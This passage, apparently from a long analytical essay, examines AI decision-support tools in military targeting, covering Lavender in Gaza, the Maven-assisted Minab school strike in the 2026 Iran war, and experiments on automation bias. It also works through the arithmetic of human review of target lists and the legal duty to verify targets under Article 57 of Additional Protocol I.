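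Sylvia initially argued that the Gospel's role in targeting was limited, but the reports on Lavender challenged that view. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (July 2024) concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It also warns that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the systems. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that such tools help identify, select and nominate targets, and can displace human judgement. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) attributes the added capacity for coercion to the combination of integration across military systems, the 10% error margin and loose definitions of a target, which commanders could have tightened without changing any code.

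*Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an investigation published in November 2026, traces the pressure to strike more targets to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. According to a summary by the Turkish state news agency (Anadolu Agency, 2026), the chief of staff told the cabinet 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When told that these were the approved targets, he replied that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings flattened. The military then turned to its AI systems, according to the summary. The investigation argues that the software made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

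### One decision about thousands of people

If the officers' account is right, the most important judgements about who was hostile were made before anyone listened to a target's voice on the phone. Whoever included civil defence workers in the training examples helped decide that people like them would score highly. The sample check used "affiliation with Hamas" as its test, and the people who accepted that test decided what would count as a mistake. Someone also chose the score above which a man could be attacked, and could expose thousands more people to attack by lowering it, without learning anything new about them.

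Senior commanders did not always make those choices. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he told Abraham.

A commander has reason to lower the threshold, since fighters left off the list may go on to kill soldiers or civilians. But needing more targets to fill a day's bombing plan is not evidence that the next man on the list is a fighter. Sylvia warns that with a low enough threshold, a campaign can become effectively indiscriminate. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis which concludes that Lavender violates the law of war.

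The military says its procedures do not allow strikes on whole categories of people without an individual assessment of each strike. Approving a list because a sample of it was 90% correct comes close to skipping the individual assessment of identity. Officers could use the sample to estimate how many of the marked people were wrongly listed, but not to identify them.

A fresh sample each time the threshold moved would at least have shown how the change affected accuracy. If each name took an hour to check, 25 analysts could check 300 newly added names in less than two days' work. Checks after strikes would also have revealed mistakes about phones and homes, but Sylvia writes that the IDF did not appear to be trying to learn from its strikes. The officers mentioned only one sample, and the military has not published that sample's result or the thresholds that followed.

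## The Minab school strike and target lists in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Unlike Lavender's disputed entries, which were new guesses about people, the school's entry was an old record of a building. It had once been correct, because the building belonged to a naval base until some time between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the US military had software that could turn such records into strike plans within minutes.

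### A thousand targets on the first day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. The count had reached 5,500 by 11 March, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, fewer than the 430 a day that Israel reported for its first five weeks in Gaza. The first day's count was about three times the 38-day average.

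A thousand strikes in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff had longer than that to think about each one, because much of the work came before the war. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building their lists.

American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Post reported that it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also matched targets with units and weapons. Klare writes that after a strike it could process the damage reports and produce a new list. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said such tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

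Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, had been part of Maven since late 2024, but reporters disagree about what it did there. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article, describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. Klare writes that commanders could use Maven and Claude together to list targets such as radar stations or missile batteries and rank them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes the largest claim, that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

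That figure is close to the number of sites that US forces struck that day, and the Post attributes the suggestions to Maven, so The Decoder may have credited one component with the output of the whole system. The other descriptions could all be true, because a model that summarises a report by writing that a building houses a radar also gives someone a reason to attack it. None of these accounts connects Claude with the entry for the school, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It has recruited OpenAI and others as replacements.

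### How the school stayed on the list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which provides intelligence to the US military, keeps a database of thousands of places that American forces might attack. Each place has a number, and one agency is responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for the Minab site's entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report.

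The changes in Minab were easy to see from above. The New York Times compared satellite images and found that a fence separating the building from the base had gone up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building were gone, and it had three public entrances, blue and pink walls, and a sports field painted on the asphalt. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school was also online, and Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up.

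In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the DIA's database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

Old imagery does not fully explain this. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery in use was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the fence and the playground were already there. Reviewers may have checked only whether the naval base still existed. In *Oops we did it again*, the blogger dolos suspects something similar in Lamerd, another Iranian town, where a US strike hit a sports centre. Dolos thinks the database probably had one rectangle around the whole compound, which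 analysts marked "no change" at each routine review. This explanation is a guess, but it is easier to believe than that several people studied a painted playground and took it for part of a naval base.

People briefed on the preliminary military inquiry told The New York Times that the DIA's file labelled the school building itself as a military target. One of the Post's sources said the file described the building as a factory, and another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list. Officers at Central Command worked out the strike coordinates from the DIA's data.

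The missiles therefore seem to have gone where the officers sent them. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes satellite images that show at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh on the school. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission found that US forces had aimed at the school building and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base. The mission saw reasonable grounds to call the attack a war crime. However, none of the public accounts shows that anyone who approved the strike knew the building was a school.

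Planners added hundreds of locations to the target set in the last weeks before the war, though the Post could not establish whether the school was one of them. The platform staff use to develop targets contained alerts about old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting. Common Dreams, also drawing on CNN, reports that senior officials received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". These warnings may have been the last good chance to catch the mistake, but commanders approved the targets anyway. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, published by CNN, reports that they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the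 school.

### Counting the dead

The missiles hit the school as parents were arriving to take their children home. The UN mission counted two missiles and 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) gives the mission's death toll as at least 156. The lower figure fits the total of at least 178 deaths in Minab and Lamerd given in Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), since 22 people died in Lamerd.

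Iranian figures are higher. Officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, while Cohen quotes state media as reporting 182 deaths, 168 of them children and 14 adults. KTNV, an American broadcaster, gave a figure of 165 in March.

The counts of children differ more than the totals, from 123 to 168. In a UN letter from July, 168 is the number of dead of all ages, so someone may have mistaken a count of all the dead for a count of children. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on lists of victims to names on body bags and caskets, which confirms individual deaths but does not show which total is right.

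### People or software

Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti in March that people, not AI, were to blame. The base was a "deliberate target", one that planners select in advance, and had probably been on a list the United States compiled over decades. They said AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. Analysts had failed to notice changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or not added it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented it. Officials also told The New York Times that human error was more likely than a failure of new technology.

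Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan, the officials named three causes: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and overreliance on AI under time pressure. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff had expected it to flag the stale or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but it did not. EconoTimes, citing the same investigation, adds that Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than the article, which lists AI as one of three causes.

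Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

The March and September accounts are mostly about different failures. People labeled the building and left the label in place after it became wrong, and the building had become a school before Palantir's platform existed. Bloomberg's sources do not dispute this, and they describe why nobody noticed the wrong label during the final planning. Their evidence is probably better because they took part in the review, whereas Albergotti's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike. All the sources are anonymous, and without the report outsiders cannot check how much weight the investigators gave to each cause.

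Bloomberg's account weakens one of Albergotti's arguments. The program Central Command was using recommended the site, apparently because it started from the military's own record, though a program instructed to search the web for schools near the base might well have found this one. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* warns that software of this kind may have "laundered" the old label by lending it "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who sees a ranked target with exact coordinates may not realise that the rank depends on a label nobody has corrected in ten years.

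No one can tell whether US forces would have hit the school without Maven. A former senior defense official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list, and President Trump had made Iran's navy a priority, so officers with older tools might have struck it too. But they would have found it much harder to prepare 1,000 targets for a single day. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, dolos blames an old-fashioned failure for this entry on the target list but allows that Maven and Claude may have "helped make the rush to a thousand targets possible". If the list had been shorter, the base at Minab might have come up for attack later, after somebody had looked at it again.

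### Who was supposed to have checked

The New York Times reports that officers at Central Command are responsible for checking what the DIA sends them. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are expected to update it with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The DIA had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, so its entry for a naval base in a small town was likely to go out of date.

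Military lawyers also review target lists, but Just Security points out that a lawyer who worked from the DIA's label would not have found the mistake. Reviewers recheck the targets in the day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images in detail. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked for this comparison before the Minab strike, and writes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the label.

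Erfan writes that cuts ordered by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had shrunk Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official looked at the site before the strike.

So the lawyers and the last reviewers depended on the DIA's label, and some of the staff expected Maven to warn them if it was out of date. Palantir did not think this was its job, which is reasonable, since it does not own the military's records and may have no way to know which are true. But if Maven recommended the site for attack, it did more than store the record. Anyone who relies on such a recommendation needs to know first that neither Palantir nor Maven has checked the facts behind it, and at least some of Central Command's staff did not know.

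American forces had made a similar mistake in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because of outdated maps. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin.

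Having many reviewers offers little protection if they all read the same file, so the number of signatures doesn't show how well an entry was checked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four reviewers misses 30% of outdated entries. If they use different evidence and make their mistakes independently, less than 1% of outdated entries get past all four (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). If the last three only confirm that the entry matches the database, 30% get past.

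CNN's sources say that commanders bypassed alerts about old data, while Bloomberg's sources say that staff expected a flag from Maven that never came. Both accounts could be right if the alerts showed only that an entry was old, not that it contradicted newer evidence. Adil Haque, a law professor quoted by Common Dreams, noted that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than ten years old. If the same alert appears on several hundred of 1,000 entries, it does not identify the one that is a school, and a commander must either postpone much of the first day's strikes or override the alerts in bulk.

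Postponing was possible, however, because a building does not move and the United States had chosen when to start the war. If rechecking a target took an hour, 100 analysts could have rechecked 1,000 targets in ten hours. The DIA and the imagery agency have "dozens, even hundreds" of analysts at the military's commands, according to The New York Times. An hour would be too short for some sites, but at Minab a few minutes with a recent satellite picture might have been enough. Commanders could also have asked for vetting, which is optional under US doctrine. One former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it.

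Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, held the command responsible and said it had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. If he is right, Maven arrived when there were too few specialists to check its output, and that shortage was one of the reasons the military wanted it.

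### Using AI to check the targets

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public data and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. Palantir said that this checking was not its responsibility, but it built a large part of it and said the new functions could find inaccuracies "that human review missed".

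*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article written before the war, describes Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, a tool that searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian buildings. The search always covers the No Strike List, a US register of certain civilian facilities around the world. The user chooses the other data sets, the size of the circle and how often to run the check. The published accounts of the Minab strike do not mention whether anyone ran it there. Some targeting experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times want targets checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any conflict.

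How well such checks work depends on the kind of mistake.

| Mistake in the target file | Comparison with a public map | Comparison with the No Strike List |
|---|---|---|
| A former military building has been a school for ten years | Probably caught | Caught only if someone has added the school |
| A building became a clinic last month | Probably missed | Probably missed |
| One corner of a listed compound is now a school | Caught if the software searches the whole compound | Caught if it does so and the school is listed |
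| Families are sheltering in a disused factory | Missed | Missed |

Minab belongs in the first row. Checking a public map would probably have exposed the mistake, since Just Security reports that the change of use was visible in open mapping data. The No Strike List is a weaker safeguard here because staff who believed the building was military had no reason to add it, and the magazine notes that the list can be out of date.

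The radius that the software searches around each aim point also matters. If it is several hundred metres, the software may flag most targets in a town, and the one alert about a school at the aim point could get lost among hundreds about schools nearby. If it is very small, the software might miss a school whose marker on the map is 50 metres out of place. Central Command would have expected civilian buildings near many of its targets. A school next to a naval base is a reason to choose a smaller weapon or a different time of day, while a school at the aim point is a reason to cancel the strike, so it would help to show the two kinds of alert separately.

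In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, ten are civilian buildings. Software that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990 would raise 107 alerts, 99 of them false alarms. Each false alarm might take an analyst an hour to clear, so 11 analysts could clear all of them in a day, whereas the same precision of about 7% would be disastrous in a list of people to attack. This is a strong argument for using AI to check target lists for civilian buildings, because the software can save many lives even if most of its alerts are wrong.

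Two of the ten civilian buildings would still be on the list. Analysts who know that the software has flagged no problem may check them less carefully than before, just as some of Central Command's staff took the lack of a warning from Maven about Minab as a sign that the intelligence was sound. The new functions give analysts better grounds for that assumption, but also make it more tempting to skip their own check.

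Public data can also be unreliable. Many online maps let anyone edit them, so an enemy could mark a barracks as a school. Even if the label is correct, soldiers may be using the school. Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was firing missiles from schools and hospitals, though his office gave the Post no evidence beyond his own remarks. A commander who believes that allegation may dismiss an alert about a school as a trick.

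Commanders also might not use such checks in a large war. David Deptula, a retired general who ran air operations over Afghanistan, told the magazine that he embraced these tools for campaigns like that one. He did not expect to use them against China, where there might be thousands of targets a day and the most important ones would be deep underground, away from civilians. The first day of the Iran war had about 1,000 targets, including one on the same block as a school.

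The alerts will help only if someone has to deal with them before the strike. Commanders had warnings in February and bypassed them to save time, and under the same pressure they could bypass better ones. A rule keeping fixed targets with unresolved alerts off the first day's list would make this harder, but it would also make the opening attack smaller. The published descriptions of the changes do not mention such a rule.

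Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative database by itself, according to The Yeshiva World. If the software finds that another site labeled as military is a school, an analyst still has to change the record by hand. Otherwise the finding stays in a separate system and the error stays in the database, as happened with the analyst's note in 2019.

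## Experiments on how people treat machine advice about targets

The Central Command staff who relied on Maven to warn them about Minab seem to have shown automation bias, which CSET describes as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Psychologists distinguish two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as at Minab. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a wrong entry on a candidate list. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject machine output they should have followed.

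Real cases rarely show which failing is more common, because nobody knows what the reviewers would have decided without the software. In an experiment, the researchers know the right answer and control when the advice is wrong.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from an earlier survey in nine countries.

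Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They judged by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did five easier rounds and five harder ones. They gave an answer, then usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in training. In about one round in nine, they received no advice, and their first answer was final.

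A computer decided at random whether the advice was right, so the advice was wrong about half the time, regardless of who supposedly gave it or how well tested that adviser supposedly was. Because there were only two possible answers, the advice was no more useful than a coin toss, but the participants did not know this.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
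| Changed their answer after advice, according to the paper's summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the paper's text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of easier rounds where that advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

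The paper gives two sets of switching rates without explaining why. In both, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. They were also less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the algorithm.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated than the public, meaning that their trust more closely matched what the adviser deserved. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Neither group treated the algorithm very differently from the human analyst. Considering how well an adviser has been tested is sensible, although it could not help anyone in this experiment.

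The public's practice score may also explain part of the gap. With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. But the cadets still made fewer of these errors after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, knowledge of AI, and attitudes to AI.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about 258 of them. Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion, which would mean that cadets rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten. Since the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, many must already have agreed with the advice and kept their answer, and the count seems to include them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate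 distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment therefore gives little support to the finding that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

It is also unclear why the cadets were more careful. West Point teaches them about AI, and they scored higher than the public on knowledge and experience of it. But the public had answered in 2022, three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. The cadets were also more sceptical. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

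The participants were student volunteers who earned a few bonus points for a survey that took about 12 minutes. Fewer than half of those invited took part. The time limits created some pressure, but far less than an operator would feel who believed a missile was coming. No participant saw a long run of correct advice, which might have led them to stop checking it. The experiment could not test errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only if they received advice.

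### Knowing a little about AI

For the public sample, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the same task to about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 from each of nine countries. These included China, Russia and American allies such as Japan and France. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice.

Participants' readiness to follow the algorithm depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. The estimate for people with the most background is less certain because only 25 participants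 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

A person who switches may be replacing a wrong answer with a right one. In a separate comparison of people who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI made good use of the algorithm about half the time, and those with the most did so nearly 70% of the time. This is some support for teaching operators about AI, but it is only a correlation, and people who study AI may differ from others in many ways.

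### A robot that answered at random

People deferred far more often in the two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The first involved 135 people recruited as university students, and the second 423 adults online. Participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage done by a drone strike, then played the operator of an armed drone.

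In each of 12 trials, the participant saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own opinion, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had said that it could make mistakes. It could not process the images, and it disagreed with the participant in half the trials, whether or not the participant was right.

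| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed, the online participants did worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot and in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. Those who changed their answer had been less sure of their first one. The online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

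These rates look much higher than the cadets', partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the advice contradicted the person, while the aircraft studies counted every round with advice. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, and hardly anyone changes an answer that the adviser has just confirmed. As a share of disagreements, the 23% in the nine-country study is therefore roughly 46%, and the cadets' 14% is roughly 28%.

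Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how well people could check the machine's advice. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare the picture with a guide. The drone participants had only their memory of a symbol shown for less than a second, and they were not told afterwards whether they or the machine had been right. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble military target identification, and their participants were civilians. Still, an officer who has 20 seconds and a voice on the phone to judge a name from Lavender also has little with which to check the software.

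In all these experiments, people committed to an answer before they received any advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the advice as a possible remedy for overtrust, but their own participants gave way to the advice even though they had answered first. Someone who reviews a candidate list sees the software's result first, because the list contains only what the software selected, and may find it even harder to form an independent opinion.

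### Experiments with military personnel

The experiment closest to real targeting had the opposite result. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

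Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detail. He and his colleagues found no automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

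This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's, but it doesn't show that they can tell a wrong target from a right one. Being more reluctant to act on software's advice is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable as the officers. Extra detail could help people notice a wrong entry or just reassure them. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely.

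The result is hard to reconcile with the 20-second reviews that officers described in Gaza. A reader commenting on Schneier's post wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew they were being studied. Another possible reason is that the officers in Gaza had permission to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. Kahn and colleagues note that if a military's procedures call for too much trust in software, the fault lies with the organisation and not with the operator's psychology. Under such procedures, even a sceptical officer might approve names quickly.

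A third result is that people may ignore the software. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested 81 trainee officers at Australia's defence academy. Each watched 12 short films, playing the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared and pulled out a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had no labels, and others had text labels like those of an AI system, which could be right or wrong.

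The labels made no significant difference. In clear footage, trainees decided correctly in 78.6% of cases with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that people ignored the labels because they could see well enough without them, so they ran a second round with darker, blurred footage. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4% overall, but the labels still had no significant effect. Only 27 people took part in that round, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

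One camera had an unusual shape, and many trainees shot the person holding it. In the researchers' model, a trainee who sees a stranger in military clothing with a wrong label has about a 32% chance of deciding correctly in clear footage and 20% in blurred footage. Correct labels did not significantly improve decisions. Both optimists and pessimists about such tools assume that soldiers will pay attention to them, according to a companion article from the Australian Army Research Centre. That assumption is more likely to hold for a candidate list than for a label on a video, because an analyst who works from a list has no other starting point.

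Other research on military personnel has measured attitudes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at two American war colleges what affects their trust in AI for strategic decisions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." A person who distrusts a computer's morals can still accept its claim that a building is an arms depot.

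### Why people check less when a system is usually right

None of these experiments shows how people treat a machine's advice after it has been good for weeks. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

This behavior is understandable. If checking an entry takes ten minutes and one entry in five is wrong, a reviewer finds a mistake about every 50 minutes. If one in 20 is wrong, finding one takes more than three hours. Most of the reviewer's effort then goes into confirming correct entries, which a commander who wants more targets may see as waste.

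A better system can therefore leave more mistakes on the list. In an invented example, a list of 1,000 entries has 200 wrong ones, and alert reviewers who catch 80% of them leave 40. After an upgrade only 50 entries are wrong, but if the reviewers have relaxed and catch 10% of them, 45 remain. The upgrade leaves fewer mistakes than before only if the reviewers catch more than 20% of the 50.

The same habit can lead to missed targets when the software leaves something out, because an analyst who has learned that the list is usually good has less reason to search the rest of the footage.

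### What human review adds to a list

The invented list from the first section had 585 entries, 90 correct and 495 wrong, so its precision was about 15%. The effect of review depends on how many correct entries the reviewers keep and how many wrong ones they remove. In every case in the table, they mistakenly remove 10% of the correct entries.

| Share of wrong entries removed | Correct entries left | Wrong entries left | Precision |
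|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 50% | 81 | about 248 | 25% |
| 80% | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| 95% | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| 98% | 81 | about 10 | 89% |

Even after reviewers remove half the wrong entries, three in four of the remaining entries are wrong. The list starts with 5.5 wrong entries for every correct one. Reviewers who keep 90% of the correct entries and let through 50% of the wrong ones improve those odds by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, to about three wrong entries for every correct one. If they let through only 5% of the wrong ones, the factor is 18.

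A reviewer who distrusts the software but cannot tell correct entries from wrong ones might reject 30% of the list. That removes 30% of the correct entries and 30% of the wrong ones, so precision stays at 15%. Fewer people or buildings are attacked, which may save lives, but each remaining entry is as likely to be wrong as before. An experiment that measures only how often people approve strikes therefore cannot show how much their review improves the list's accuracy.

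The results of Holbrook and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much deference could weaken review. Their students were right 72% of the time before they saw the robot's answer. Reviewers who judged this list equally well, without knowing how the software had classified the entries, would keep about 65 correct entries and 138 wrong ones, for a precision of 32%. But a candidate list in effect tells reviewers that the software classified every entry as a target. If they gave way in 58% of the cases where they disagreed, they would restore about 208 of the 357 wrong entries they had been ready to remove. Precision would then be only about 19%, hardly better than with no review. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because the students gave way less often when their first answer was correct. Even so, deference could remove most of the benefit of review.

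To remove 95% of the wrong entries, reviewers would need evidence that the software did not use. For a vehicle, this could be a sharper image from another angle or a report of where friendly units are. For a building, reviewers would need a recent picture and a search of public maps, and for a person, they would need evidence of who is using the phone and what that person does. Two checks that each caught 78% of the wrong entries and kept 95% of the correct ones would together reach the 77% precision in the table if their mistakes were independent.

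At 20 seconds per entry, one person could go through all 585 in three and a quarter hours. If each of the two checks took half an hour, which is a guess, and only the entries that passed the first went on to the second, the work would take about 390 hours, or roughly a week for ten analysts. People in the experiments had only seconds to look at a picture, so the results can't be used to work out how long an analyst needs to reach 95%, or whether one can.

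A military could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding entries it knows to be wrong to their lists and counting how many they remove. In a statement in the NZ Herald, the Israeli military said its tools had made targeting more accurate, but it did not include such a figure. The Australian results are closer to what is needed, since an army research centre published them and they include the trainees' mistakes. However, they measure decisions to shoot at a visible person rather than the share of wrong entries that analysts remove from a target list.

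## The legal duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. The law of war sets no figure for how many wrong entries reviewers must catch.

### The treaty and the states outside it

Under Article 57, attackers must try to verify that a target is a military objective, not a civilian or civilian object, and that it has no special protection, such as a hospital has. When there is doubt, Article 50 treats a person as a civilian, and Article 52 presumes that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, is not being used to help the enemy's military action. This presumption does not cover a depot inside a military base.

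The word "feasible" was a compromise. In one ICRC draft, attackers "shall ensure" that they have properly identified their targets. British negotiators objected that this absolute obligation was unrealistic. States now generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, considering humanitarian and military needs. Whether a commander has broken Article 57 therefore depends on whether they did everything feasible to check the target, not on whether the strike hit a school or a tank.

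The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. All three are still bound by customary law, the rules that arise when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The ICRC's study of customary law includes the duty to verify, and Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, writes that the United States does not dispute this. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the duty probably also applies in wars against armed groups.

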